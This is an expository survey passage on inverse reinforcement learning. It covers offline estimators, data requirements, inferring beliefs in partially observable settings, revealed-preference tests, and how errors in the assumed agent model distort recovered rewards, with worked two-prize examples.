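Adusumilli and Eckardt (2019), in *Temporal-Difference estimation of dynamic discrete choice models*, adapt Hotz and Miller's method to continuous states and unknown transitions. They approximate the feature counts expected after each action by φ(s, a) · ω, where φ is a list of k chosen basis functions, such as powers of mileage, and ω holds their weights. For a feature f, the mismatch at one recorded step is

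f(s, a) + γφ(s′, a′) · ω − φ(s, a) · ω.

They choose ω so that this mismatch, multiplied by each basis function in turn, averages zero over the record. Because they never square it, using a single observed next state causes no bias. The solution is

ω = [Σ φ(s, a)(φ(s, a) − γφ(s′, a′))ᵀ]⁻¹ Σ φ(s, a) f(s, a),

with both sums running over the record. A similar system, using estimated choice probabilities, gives the noise bonus, and the last step is the same as Hotz and Miller's. With 100 basis functions, solving each system takes about a million operations, however many states there are. If every state and action has its own basis function, the results are identical to Hotz and Miller's with transitions estimated by counting. For the ten runs, this gives the same count of 0.8 for the big prize after going at S.

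Adusumilli and Eckardt prove that the approximation error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error the basis functions allow. This bound is reassuring at γ = 0.9, where the factor is 10, but not at Rust's γ = 0.9999, where it is 10,000. With continuous states, errors in the values also affect θ, so Adusumilli and Eckardt add a correction term and estimate the values and θ on separate parts of the data. They report that their method is much faster than earlier ones, except in problems with a shortcut like the engine reset, where the speeds are similar.

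This method needs a reward that is linear in known features. GLADIUS, the method in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, allows neural-network rewards. It keeps the squared mismatch but trains a second network to estimate the excess caused by random transitions, then subtracts that excess.

Van der Laan and colleagues also allow any form of reward, using only standard prediction tools. In the simplest version of their method, GenPQR, the observer knows the reward g(s) of one anchor action J in every state:

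1. Train a classifier to predict the agent's actions, which gives an estimate of log π(a | s).
2. Fit a function Q by regressing log π(a | s) − g(s) + γQ(s′, J) on s and a. Put the fitted Q back into the formula and repeat until it settles.
3. Calculate the reward as r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, J) + g(s).

In the two-prize example with σ = 1, going is the anchor and has zero reward. At M, Q is log 0.731 = −0.313 for stopping and log 0.269 = −1.313 for going, which correctly gives the big prize a reward of 1. At S, Q is log 0.336 = −1.091 for stopping and log 0.664 + 0.9 × (−1.313) = −1.591 for going, which correctly gives the small prize a reward of 0.5.

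The observer can fix the average reward in each state instead of the reward of one action. This helps when another data set contains outcomes but not actions. In a simulation with 20 actions, adding 5,000 trajectories without recorded actions cut the mean squared error of the reward from 0.44 to 0.21.

Van der Laan and colleagues compared GenPQR with DeepPQR, an earlier method that learns its anchor values only from the steps where the agent took the anchor action. Both methods used the policy that AIRL had learned but not its reward. With 200 trajectories and a rare anchor action, GenPQR's mean squared error was 0.91 and DeepPQR's was 2.60, and GenPQR took about 30% less time. With 2,500 trajectories and a common anchor action, the errors were 0.60 for GenPQR and 0.70 for DeepPQR. The anchor action's true reward was zero in these simulations, so they did not test what happens when the observer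 is wrong about that reward.

Robots choose from a continuous range of movements. For this setting, *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called LFIRL. It first trains a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into actions like the agent's by removing the noise in steps. The network learns the slope of log π(a | s) with respect to the action, which shows which small changes to an action would make it more probable. For a softmax agent, this equals the slope of Q divided by σ, so LFIRL can fit Q by matching slopes. It then estimates V from Q and takes the reward to be Q − γV(s′).

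Slopes don't determine the overall level of Q in each state, so the method must supply one number per state. Chen and colleagues choose these numbers mainly to keep the squared rewards small, and set the value to zero where an episode ends. Applying this rule to the two-prize agent at σ = 1, with all four state-action pairs weighted equally, gives a reward of 0.49 for the big prize and 0.02 for the small one. These rewards reproduce the agent's choices exactly, but they make the small prize look almost worthless.

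The method nevertheless did well on simulated tasks. The table gives the average correlation with the true reward over six tasks, and the training time in hours for two of them. LFIRL's times include training the diffusion policy. IQ-Learn learns Q directly, and DRAIL is a version of GAIL with a diffusion model as its discriminator.

| Method | Correlation with true reward | Hours, small maze | Hours, kitchen robot |
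|---|---|---|---|
| LFIRL | 0.77 | 0.43 | 1.87 |
| AIRL | 0.66 | 1.38 | 9.55 |
| DRAIL | 0.63 | 1.70 | 3.33 |
| IQ-Learn | 0.53 | 6.88 | 13.72 |

Chen and colleagues call LFIRL fully offline, but it also uses a data set from a simple reference policy, such as one that picks actions at random. Someone has to collect that data in the agent's environment, which is easy in a simulated maze but not in a hospital.

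### How much data is needed

For GenPQR, van der Laan and colleagues prove that the typical error in the reward is at most of the order of

√(C₁C₂)/(1 − γ) × [ε + √(d_Q/n) + √(d_π/(pn))],

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here n is the number of recorded steps, d_Q and d_π measure how flexible the models of Q and the policy are, and ε is the error that remains because the model of Q cannot represent the truth. The smallest probability of any action in any state is p. C₁ is the largest value of 1/π(J | s), and C₂ measures how well the record covers the situations that an agent always taking the anchor action would reach.

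Apart from ε, the bound halves when the observer has four times as much data. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes it ten times larger, which takes a hundred times as much data to offset. The bound also depends on the choice of anchor. Zurcher replaced engines so rarely that, with "replace" as the anchor, C₁ would be at least 136. With "keep" as the anchor, C₁ would be much smaller, but the observer would have to know the running costs in advance, which Rust wanted to find out.

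More variables also increase the need for data, even when the observer no longer has to list the states. In Adusumilli and Eckardt's theorem, the error in the estimated feature counts is of order k/√n + k^(−α). Increasing k, the number of basis functions, reduces the second term but increases the first. With standard basis functions, α is the number of times the true function can be differentiated, divided by the number of variables. If the function can be differentiated twice and the observer chooses the best k, halving the error takes about 8 times as much data with one variable and about 128 times as much with five. The error in θ can shrink faster because of the correction term.

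An observer who wants the whole feasible reward set may benefit more from adding different demonstrators than from recording the same ones for longer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* bounds how far the truly optimal policy can fall short under any reward left in the set. One of its bounds is the distance between that policy's visit frequencies and those of some mixture of the demonstrators, plus the mixture's allowed shortfall. Once the observer knows each demonstrator's frequencies accurately, more runs by the same demonstrators do not lower this bound.

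## Agents that cannot see the whole state

A doctor may have to guess a patient's disease, and an animal may have to guess where the food is, whereas Google's drivers always knew which of the 200 million road segments they were on. An agent that cannot see the whole state acts on its belief state, so an observer must infer what it believed as well as what it wanted.

A separate problem arises when the agent sees everything but the observer doesn't, for example when the agent is a robot that passes behind a wall. Bogert and Doshi (2014) dealt with this by computing feature counts from only the visible steps, according to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018). When the agent itself can't see part of the state, the observer has to account for that limited view because it changes the agent's decisions.

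### Acting on a belief

After each action a and observation o, the agent updates its belief in two steps. It uses the transition probabilities to predict the next state, then multiplies the predicted probability of each state s′ by O(o | s′, a), the probability of observing o there:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a).

The sum runs over the current states s, and dividing by P(o | b, a) makes the new probabilities add up to one.

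Suppose the two-prize agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the prize at M is still there. A light at S is on 80% of the time if the prize is there and 30% of the time if it is gone. If the agent sees that the light is on, its belief rises to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.15) ≈ 0.73. If the light is off, its belief falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.35) ≈ 0.22. Under the true rewards, going is worth about 0.65 if the light is on and 0.2 if it is off, while stopping is worth 0.5, so the agent goes if the light is on and stops otherwise.

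An observer who knows these beliefs learns that 0.2b ≤ a ≤ 0.65b, whereas the original record implied only that a ≤ 0.9b. Changes in the agent's beliefs can therefore narrow the set of possible rewards, much as changes to the road did.

The forward problem, however, becomes much harder. With 20 hidden states, a belief is 19 independent numbers, and a grid with ten levels for each has up to 10¹⁹ points. Planning over histories instead of beliefs doesn't help, since an agent with two actions and two observations has over a million possible histories after ten steps. There are also infinitely many policies, because a policy must assign an action to each of infinitely many beliefs, so the observer can no longer compare the agent's policy with every alternative, even in principle.

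### Belief or desire?

If the agent at S thinks the big prize is there with probability q, "go" shows only that

a ≤ 0.9qb.

An agent that gives the prize a probability of 0.6 and values it at 1 satisfies this only if a, the value of the small prize, is at most 0.54. The same limit applies to an agent that is certain of the prize and values it at 0.6. We therefore cannot tell from a single choice whether an agent is doubtful about something it wants a lot or confident about something it wants less.

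One way to separate the agent's beliefs from its rewards is to know how reliable its sensors are. If the observer knows how reliable the light is, what the agent saw and what it believed beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the agent's belief q, and only the rewards remain unknown.

Another approach is to assume the reward and infer the beliefs. Tennis players presumably want to win, so Anderson and colleagues (2025) assumed that goal and used players' choices of serve to infer what they believed about their chances. But if a server is also saving energy for a later set, the resulting choices will look like evidence of a wrong belief.

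A third way is to vary the evidence. Suppose both of the agents above value the small prize at 0.5 and follow a softmax rule with σ = 0.5 and ordinary action values. Each goes 52% of the time. If someone then shows them that the prize is there, the doubtful agent goes 69% of the time, while the confident one still goes 52%.

Weaker evidence may not be enough, especially if the agent is a perfect maximiser. Suppose the agent starts going once the evidence favours the prize by two to one. If it began with even odds, its belief is then 2/3, so a = 0.6b. If it began with odds of two to one against the prize, its belief is then 1/2, so a = 0.45b. The observer sees the same switch in both cases, so the switch alone can't show which value of a is right.

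People routinely guess at someone's beliefs and desires together. Baker (2012), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, modelled this as Bayesian inference over a POMDP. The model assumes that the person being watched plans approximately rationally, and finds the combination of beliefs and desires that best explains their movements. Baker compared the model's inferences with the judgments of people who watched agents moving through simple two-dimensional scenes, and reports that Bayesian models of this kind were highly accurate across three sets of experiments. These results are evidence about how people interpret actions, but people's interpretations may be wrong in the same way as the model's.

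Baker wrote a model for each kind of scene. *AutoToM* (2025) automates the modeling by proposing an agent model, inferring beliefs and goals with it, and adjusting the model as needed. No one has to decide in advance which mental states matter, but the observer has even more ways to explain the same action.

### Constraints from a known policy

Choi and Kim (2011) extended Ng and Russell's linear inequalities to POMDPs in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*. They assume that the observer knows the transitions, the sensors and the agent's starting belief, and that the agent's beliefs are correct.

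Their first case is a policy already written down, such as the rules of an automated telephone system. They represent it as a *finite-state controller*, a diagram in which each node has an action and each observation leads to a next node. The value of being at a given node in a given hidden state satisfies a system of linear equations, so it is linear in the reward, as for a fully known policy in an MDP.

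In the tiger problem, one of their tests, an agent faces two doors, one hiding a reward of 10 and the other a tiger that carries a penalty of 100. Listening carries a penalty of 1 and gives the tiger's true side 85% of the time. At their discount factor of 0.75, the best policy is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, then open the opposite door, after which the problem starts again. If the observer knows the penalty for listening and the reward for the right door, this policy implies a penalty for finding the tiger of between about 34 and 164. With a smaller penalty, the agent would open a door at a lead of one sound, and with a larger one, it would wait for a lead of three.

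Choi and Kim turn a controller into constraints by comparing each of its nodes with possible replacements. A replacement can take any action and lead to any existing node after each observation. In their "heaven or hell" problem, a traveller has to visit a priest to learn which of two places is heaven. With 4 actions, 18 nodes and 11 observations, there are 4 × 18¹¹ possible replacements, or about 260 trillion.

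They reduce this number by considering only replacements that change what happens after a single observation. A node's value is its immediate reward plus a separate contribution from each observation, so if changing what happens after several observations improves the node, at least one of those changes must improve it alone. This leaves 3,260 replacements in the heaven-or-hell problem, and the whole calculation took 6 seconds. Choi and Kim check the inequalities only at beliefs the agent can reach, so satisfying all of them does not guarantee that the policy is optimal at every belief.

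They then choose a reward by its margin, with an L1 penalty. In four of their five problems, planning with the chosen reward gave a policy as good as the original under the true reward. In the fifth, a rover had to decide which rocks were worth sampling, and the new policy's value was 13.4 below the original's 21.1. The original policy was still optimal under the recovered reward, so the constraints had worked, but the margin rule had picked a bad reward from those that satisfied them.

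Even successful recoveries reveal little about what the agent wanted. The true reward in the heaven-or-hell problem was 1 for heaven and −1 for hell. The recovered reward instead gave the traveller 1 for every step along its usual route, including the walk to the priest. If the priest moved, an agent with the true reward would look for the priest in the new place, while one with the recovered reward would still be rewarded for following the old path.

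### Reconstructing beliefs from a record

If the observer has only records of actions and observations, Choi and Kim run the belief update along each record to recover what the agent believed at every step. They replace each feature by its expected value under that belief, so if the traveller thinks it has a 70% chance of standing in heaven, the heaven feature counts as 0.7. Adding these values up gives feature counts. Choi and Kim then alternate between choosing weights and planning, as Ng and Russell did for sampled trajectories, except that each round requires solving a POMDP. They keep the weights whose policy came closest to the agent's record.

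"Closest" can refer to the two policies' estimated values or to their feature counts, and the choice made a large difference. The table gives the true value of the policy planned from the recovered reward, using 2,000 recorded trajectories.

| Problem | Number of features | Agent's own policy | Comparing values | Comparing feature counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heaven or hell | 5 | 8.64 | 8.49 | 8.64 |
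| Heaven or hell | 20 | 8.64 | 5.70 | 8.64 |
| Rover | 11 | 21.11 | 20.84 | 20.05 |
| Rover | 1,024 | 21.11 | −26.42 | 17.83 |

Choi and Kim explain that quite different weights can produce very similar values, so a small difference in value is weak evidence that the weights are right. Feature counts do not depend on the weights. The rover's 11 features already described the structure of its true reward, while the 1,024 features represented nearly every state and action separately, which is closer to what an observer with no prior knowledge would face.

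Across these experiments, solving POMDPs took 79% of the computing time on average. With 1,024 features, the value-based method took more than eight hours, although the rover problem has only 129 states.

Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales*, reduce the data needed by letting the observer specify part of the task in advance. The observer does this in temporal logic, a formal language for rules such as "never enter the water before reaching the bridge", and then needs demonstrations only to infer what the rules don't specify. The method also uses causal entropy, which avoids some of the computation, though the forward problem remains non-convex. An earlier version, *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* (2021), acknowledges that the observer still has to know the transitions and the sensors.

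### When the agent misunderstands its task

A real animal may not know the true transition probabilities, even after long training. In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) therefore infer both the agent's reward function and its beliefs about the task. They assume that the agent understands the structure of the task but may have the wrong parameter values, and that it acts almost optimally given those values.

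In the foraging task, an animal moves between two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random in each box, and a coloured light gives an unreliable hint about whether any is there. The animal must press a button to open a box, and both pressing the button and walking carry a penalty. It can also rest between the boxes for a small reward. The unknown parameters θ include these penalties, the rates at which the animal thinks food comes and goes, and how informative it thinks the colours are.

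The observer sees the actions, the colours and the food, but not the beliefs. To handle these, Wu and colleagues divide each belief into a limited number of levels and use expectation-maximization, a standard method for fitting models with hidden variables:

1. Start with a guess at θ and solve the agent's POMDP, which gives a softmax policy over the belief levels.
2. Use the record to calculate how probable each belief level was at every moment, given that θ.
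3. Adjust θ to make the recorded actions and the changes in belief more probable, weighting each possible belief by its probability from step 2.
4. Repeat until the likelihood stops rising.

The likelihood never falls from one round to the next, but the search can end at a local maximum. The beliefs remain uncertain even for a known θ because the model lets them drift at random between neighbouring levels.

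Wu and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 steps from a simulated agent with mistaken beliefs. In the first box, for example, food appeared with probability 0.15 per step and disappeared with probability 0.05, but the agent believed these were 0.2 and 0.1. The method's estimates of the agent's beliefs at each step correlated strongly with its actual beliefs. A second agent built from the estimated parameters was similar to the first in how often it chose each action, how much time it spent in each place and how long it waited between presses.

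The estimated parameters were less accurate. The estimated agent expected food to appear more often and disappear less often than the real agent did, which would make it press the button more. The method offset this by assigning a larger penalty for pressing.

A simplified calculation shows how this happens. After emptying the first box, the agent thinks the chance that it contains food is 0.20 after one step and 0.34 after two. If the agent ignores the colours and considers only the next press, then pressing after two steps but not after one implies a cost between 0.20 and 0.34. An agent with correct beliefs would put the chances at 0.15 and 0.27, so the same behaviour would imply a cost between those two values. Any cost between 0.20 and 0.27 fits both agents.

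Wu and colleagues attribute the errors to limited data and expect more data to reduce them. That is reasonable if the two kinds of parameter affect behaviour even slightly differently, as the colours probably ensure here. But an observer who has one estimate and no measure of its uncertainty could easily misjudge the animal's beliefs and wrongly report that it dislikes pressing buttons.

### One policy for a whole family of agents

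Dividing beliefs into levels works for two boxes but not for an animal steering through space, whose belief covers its position, direction and speed. In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019) approximate the belief by a normal distribution, which a mean and a covariance matrix describe completely. An extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects, updates both after each observation.

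They also avoid solving the forward problem again for every trial θ by training a single neural network that takes the belief and θ as inputs and returns an action. During training, they keep drawing new random values of θ, so the network learns how agents with many different beliefs and rewards would behave. To fit a particular agent, they keep the network fixed and adjust θ to make the recorded actions more probable. Training takes a lot of computation, but the observer does it only once and can then fit any number of animals on the same task.

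The test was a simulated version of a neuroscience task in which an animal steers towards a "firefly" that flashes briefly in a virtual world. The animal gets a reward if it stops close enough to where the firefly was. In almost all cases, the agent's true parameters lay within the 95% intervals around the estimates, and the estimated beliefs closely matched the real ones.

However, the parameters in this test were the agent's assumptions about how far each steering command moves it and how noisy that movement is, not its rewards. An animal that stops short of the firefly may think it has travelled further than it has, or it may not find the extra distance worth the effort. Recovering the agent's assumptions about movement doesn't show that the method can tell these two explanations apart.

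Daptardar and colleagues assume the agent saw the most probable observation at each step. In a later paper with the same title, Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020) treat the animal's sensory noise as private and average over many possible observation sequences, each weighted by how well it fits the recorded actions. They report that this recovers both the reward and the internal model of simulated agents. Wu, Kwon and colleagues (2020) also recovered both for simulated agents in *Rational thoughts in neural codes*, as a step towards interpreting neural recordings.

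Simulated agents are a favourable test because they do maximise reward given their beliefs. Before fitting a model that assumes an animal acts on its beliefs, an experimenter can check whether it does. *Inference-Based Decisions in a Hidden State Foraging Task* describes a suitable design. Only one of two sites can provide food at any time, and attempts at that site often fail. A single reward therefore proves that the animal is at the right site, and further rewards add no information. An animal that infers the hidden state should leave after the same number of failures whether it has had one reward or ten, while an animal that only keeps a running total of successes and failures should tolerate more failures after ten.

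Human eye movements offer another test. *Computational elements of natural vision* describes an experiment in which people watch two places for events whose probability changes from moment to moment. The picture doesn't determine where they look, so their eye movements reveal something about their changing beliefs.

### When the observer does not know what the agent saw

Some records omit the agent's observations altogether. A doctor who tries a treatment learns from how patients respond, but a data set may list only the patients and the treatments. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (2021) addresses this case, where the observer must infer how an agent's beliefs changed without seeing the outcomes that changed them. It also drops the assumption that the agent learns by Bayes' rule.

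Economists have another approach that requires no model of the sensors, but the observer must know the true state on each occasion, at least afterwards. In the example of the agent with the light, an observer who doesn't know the light exists sees only that the prize is there half the time, and that the agent goes 80% of the time when the prize is there and 30% of the time when it is gone.

The prize was there on 73% of the occasions when the agent went. If a were above 0.65b, the agent could have done better by stopping on all those occasions. The prize was there on 22% of the occasions when the agent stopped, so if a were below 0.2b, it could have done better by going. The observer therefore obtains the same two limits as before, 0.2b ≤ a ≤ 0.65b, without knowing anything about the light. This works for any source of information, provided that the agent interprets it correctly.

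The test can also cover agents that decide how closely to look. In economics, *rational inattention* means that information has a cost and the agent acquires only as much as is worth that cost. Suppose both prizes double in value while the cost of information stays the same. Better information is now worth more to the agent, so it should not make worse choices than before. With the original prizes, its choices earn 0.585 on average. If, after the doubling, the agent went 70% of the time when the prize was there and 40% of the time when it was gone, those choices would have earned only 0.54 at the original prize values, and no cost of information could explain both patterns.

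Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, covers tests of this kind alongside an older one for shoppers, due to the economist Sydney Afriat. A shopper who buys the bundle βₖ at prices αₖ on trip k is maximising some utility that increases with every good if and only if there are numbers φₖ and λₖ > 0 such that

φₛ ≤ φₖ + λₖ αₖ · (βₛ − βₖ) for every pair of trips k and s.

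Here φₖ is the utility of the bundle and λₖ is the value of an extra dollar on that trip. For N trips, this is a linear program with 2N unknowns. It has no solution if, for example, a shopper buys one apple and two loaves when apples cost $1 and loaves $2, then buys two apples and one loaf when the prices are swapped. On each trip the other bundle would have cost $4 instead of $5, so the shopper would have to strictly prefer each bundle to the other.

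Revealed-preference tests first check whether any suitable objective exists, the same question Kalman asked about feedback laws. If one does, the solutions to the test's inequalities give a set of utilities. Krishnamurthy argues that a single estimate is not useful here, because any increasing transformation of a utility explains the same purchases. The main application in Krishnamurthy's monograph is an enemy radar that adjusts its settings in response to a drone. The drone's operator wants to know whether the radar is optimising anything and, if so, how it will respond next.

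Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak (2020) applied a test for rational inattention to comments on YouTube. They sorted users into groups and found that most groups commented in a way consistent with maximising a utility while limiting the attention they used. This finding tells us less if behaviour with no such purpose would often pass the test too. With few decision problems, or ones that differ little, almost anything may pass. An observer who can choose the problems can make the test stricter, and Krishnamurthy shows how to choose probes that minimise the chance of mistaking another kind of agent for a maximiser.

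## When the assumed agent model is wrong

A recovered reward can fit every recorded action and still be wrong if the observer is wrong about how the agent plans. Suppose the two-prize agent goes at S instead of taking the small prize, and the observer believes that it looks only one step ahead. Such an agent would be choosing between the small prize and nothing, so the observer concludes that the small prize's value, a, is at most 0, although it is actually 0.5.

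Noisy choices do not reveal the mistake, since with soft values and σ = 0.5 the observer can match the agent's choices at S exactly by setting a = −0.46. Like the trivial reward, this estimate fails on the half-blocked road, because an agent without foresight would ignore the change.

The opposite mistake leads the observer to underestimate distant rewards. An agent that looks only one step ahead stops at S and takes 0.5. An observer who wrongly assumes that it plans further ahead, and knows that a = 0.5, concludes that the big prize is worth at most 0.56. *Human irrationality* (2021), by Chan, Critch and Dragan, gives a similar example on a grid, where a person who sees at most four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward without noticing a larger one further away.

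Observers can also be wrong about the agent's options. If the agent never noticed the small prize, its "go" gives no information about a, but the observer still infers that a ≤ 0.9b. Freedman, Shah and Dragan study such errors in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021). In the most extreme case, the agent picks the best option it has, but all the other options the observer thinks it had are better under the true reward. The observer then takes the worst option in the assumed set to be the best, and moves towards the opposite reward.

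### Many planners, many rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot separate how an agent plans from what it wants. They call the rule that turns a reward into a policy a *planner*. A planner p and a reward R are compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. For any policy, every reward belongs to a compatible pair, because some planner produces that policy whatever the reward. Here are four pairs that fit the two-prize agent.

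| Planner | Reward | Why the agent goes at S and stops at M |
|---|---|---|
| Far-sighted, maximises reward | a = 0.5, b = 1 | 0.9 beats 0.5, and 1 beats 0 |
| Far-sighted, minimises reward | a = −0.5, b = −1 | −0.9 is lower than −0.5, and −1 is lower than 0 |
| One-step, maximises reward | 1 for each observed action, 0 for any other | 1 beats 0 in both states |
| Ignores reward | 0 for everything | it always does this |

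Watching the agent on other roads helps with shaping, but it cannot separate the maximiser from the minimiser. Minimising −R is the same calculation as maximising R, so the two agree in every environment. Either pair is enough to predict the agent, but helping it requires knowing which pair is right, because in one account it likes the prizes and in the other it hates them and always makes the worst choice. Armstrong and Mindermann add a result from Everitt and colleagues (2017) that, whatever policy a helper follows, there is some reward under which that policy loses at least half the most that any policy could lose under any reward.

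Preferring simpler pairs gives the observer little reason to reject the minimiser or the last two pairs in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward. By this measure the minimiser is hardly more complex than the maximiser, since its program needs only two extra minus signs. The programs for the last two pairs are at most a few lines longer than the shortest program for any compatible pair. This is because a program for any compatible pair can compute the policy by applying the planner to the reward, and a few more lines turn that policy into either of the two pairs.

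A realistic account of a person is probably much longer. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full description of the planner would have to specify the size of that effect and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the realistic account is longer, and support this with evidence that people disagree about what is rational. The result also depends on the programming language, because one could design a language in which the realistic pair has the shortest program. They exclude such languages by requiring short programs for basic operations such as negation.

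Simplicity alone is not a sufficient guide, but a modest further assumption can narrow the options considerably. Assuming that the agent usually does better than chance by its own standards is enough to reject the model in which it minimises its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, because no amount of observed behaviour can establish them. They infer that people share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

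### Where the missing assumptions could come from

Psychology can supply some of them. Tian, Sun and Tomizuka (2020), in *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games*, infer two agents' reward weights together with their depth of reasoning and their attitude to risk. A level-1 agent treats the other as someone who does not reason strategically, a level-2 agent treats the other as level 1, and so on. For risk, they use a formula from prospect theory, a psychological theory of choice under uncertainty, in which an agent treats a probability p as

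w(p) = p^η / (p^η + (1 − p)^η)^(1/η).

With η = 0.5, the agent treats a 5% chance as if it were 16% and a 50% chance as if it were 35%. In a simulated navigation task, the method recovered rewards more accurately than one that assumed no distortion. However, it assumes that agents follow these formulas, and the observer still has to specify how a level-0 agent behaves.

The observer can also watch the agent in tasks whose rewards the observer has set. If the observer offers 0.5 at S and 1 at M and the agent stops at S, the observer learns that the agent is short-sighted or impatient, and can use this when the rewards are unknown. This works only if the agent plans the same way in both tasks. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn general biases from demonstrations across similar tasks. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022)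 reports that they concluded this is difficult without prior knowledge. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a learner of this kind that starts from a noisily rational planner and adapts it to systematic mistakes, so it too begins with an assumption about rationality.

The observer could also ask people what they want, as Pynadath and colleagues did when they took reward weights from survey rankings. But answers are also behaviour, so the observer needs a model of how people answer too. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's assessments of their own values change with the order of the questions.

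### Which errors are tolerable

No model of a person will be exactly right. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which errors in the model still let an observer with unlimited data recover a usable reward. A reward is usable if it has the same best policies as the true reward or, by a stricter standard, if it ranks all policies in the same order.

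| Assumed agent | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect maximiser | none | none |
| Softmax with ordinary action values | any choice rule that makes the best actions the most likely | wrong temperature |
| Softmax with soft values | no simple description | wrong temperature |

The result in the middle row is encouraging but limited. Suppose the two-prize agent takes the better action 60% of the time, however much is at stake. An observer who assumes the ordinary softmax rule with σ = 1 infers that b = 0.41 and a = −0.04. Under those rewards it is still best to go at S and stop at M, as the theorem guarantees. But on the half-blocked road, going is best under the inferred rewards, while stopping is best under the true ones.

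Under all three models, even a small error in the discount factor or the transitions can do a lot of harm. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves this, though Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2022 that such an error would do little harm. They measure the distance between two rewards after removing differences due to shaping and scale. Rewards that rank all policies identically are at distance 0, and opposite rewards are at distance 1. An arbitrarily small error in either the discount factor or the transitions can lead to a distance of about 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the rewards.

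If the observer assumes a slightly wrong discount factor, shaping can produce a reward that fits the record but would have made the agent act differently. Suppose the agent's discount factor is 0.91, but the observer assumes 0.9 and does not know the reward for going. Shaping the true reward with h(M) = 1,000 gives 900 for going at S, −999 for stopping at M and −1,000 for going on there. At 0.9, going at S is worth 900 − 0.9 × 999 = 0.9, so this reward fits the record. At 0.91, it is worth 900 − 0.91 × 999 = −9.09, so an agent with this reward would have stopped at S.

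Few observers would choose such a reward, and fixing the reward for going rules it out. If the true discount factor is 0.9 and the observer knows that going earns nothing, the observer infers from the noisy agent's choices that a = 0.49 when assuming a discount factor of 0.89, and a = 0.39 when assuming 0.8. The errors in a are in proportion to the error in the assumed discount factor. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward is still among them.

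They also prove that small errors in the observed policy can reverse the recovered reward under any choice model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward. This happens when the agent is nearly indifferent. At σ = 1, an agent with b = 0.01 stops at M 50.25% of the time, and one with b = −0.01 stops 49.75% of the time, so an error of half a percentage point changes the sign of b. If the agent stops 73% of the time, the same error changes b only from 1 to about 1.03. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the analysis to wider classes of choice models.

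Hong and colleagues ask when a more accurate model of a person guarantees a more accurate estimate of the reward. They measure the model's error by the KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the true and the assumed action probabilities. They prove that when actions are continuous, as with steering angles, even a tiny divergence can produce a squared reward error of more than half the largest possible. Their proof constructs a person who differs from the model only at the exact actions recorded. A narrow spike in probability at one recorded angle barely changes the overall distribution but greatly changes the likelihood. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice.

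They also prove a reassuring bound. If the log-probability of every action, as a function of the reward parameters θ, curves downwards by at least a constant c, the expected squared error in θ is at most 2/c times the average divergence over the states the person visits.

Suppose σ = 1 and b = 1, and the agent stops at M 78% of the time instead of the 73% that the softmax rule implies. The divergence is then 0.0064. If the observer knows that b lies between −2 and 2, c is 0.105 and the error in b is at most 0.35. The actual error is 0.27. If b could be anywhere between −5 and 5, the bound would rise to 1.38, which is too loose to be very useful.

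Hong and colleagues tested simulated biases and one derived from human players in grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, and found that small model errors did not cause large reward errors. Skalse and Abate object that the analysis assumes a unique best-fitting reward, which real problems seldom have, and that values of θ as close as 0.01 and −0.01 can represent opposite rewards. Both objections are sound, so the bound is useful to an observer estimating a few well-identified parameters, such as Rust's two costs, but of little help to one estimating a separate reward for every state and action.

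### When irrationality helps

An irrational agent's reward function can be easier to infer than a rational agent's if the observer knows how the agent is irrational. *Human irrationality* compares observers who know the type of irrationality with observers who always assume a softmax rule. In random decision problems and a driving task, using the wrong model hurt the reward estimates far more than any of the irrationalities did, and some irrationalities improved them.

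The two-prize example shows how this can happen. Suppose the observer knows the agent's horizon and full policy. With the true reward (0.5, 1), a far-sighted agent's policy leaves 132 degrees of possible reward directions. A one-step agent stops in both states, which shows that both prizes are positive and leaves 90 degrees. With a reward of (1, 1), the far-sighted agent's policy is more informative. Both agents stop in both states, but the far-sighted one has turned down the big prize to do so, so its policy leaves 48 degrees, compared with 90 for the one-step agent.

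### Demonstrators of limited skill

An observer can sometimes say how large an agent's mistakes are without knowing how they arise. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* requires an upper bound on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal, and keeps every reward function under which all demonstrators stay within their bounds. The method doesn't require a rule for how demonstrators choose actions, but the bounds must be correct.

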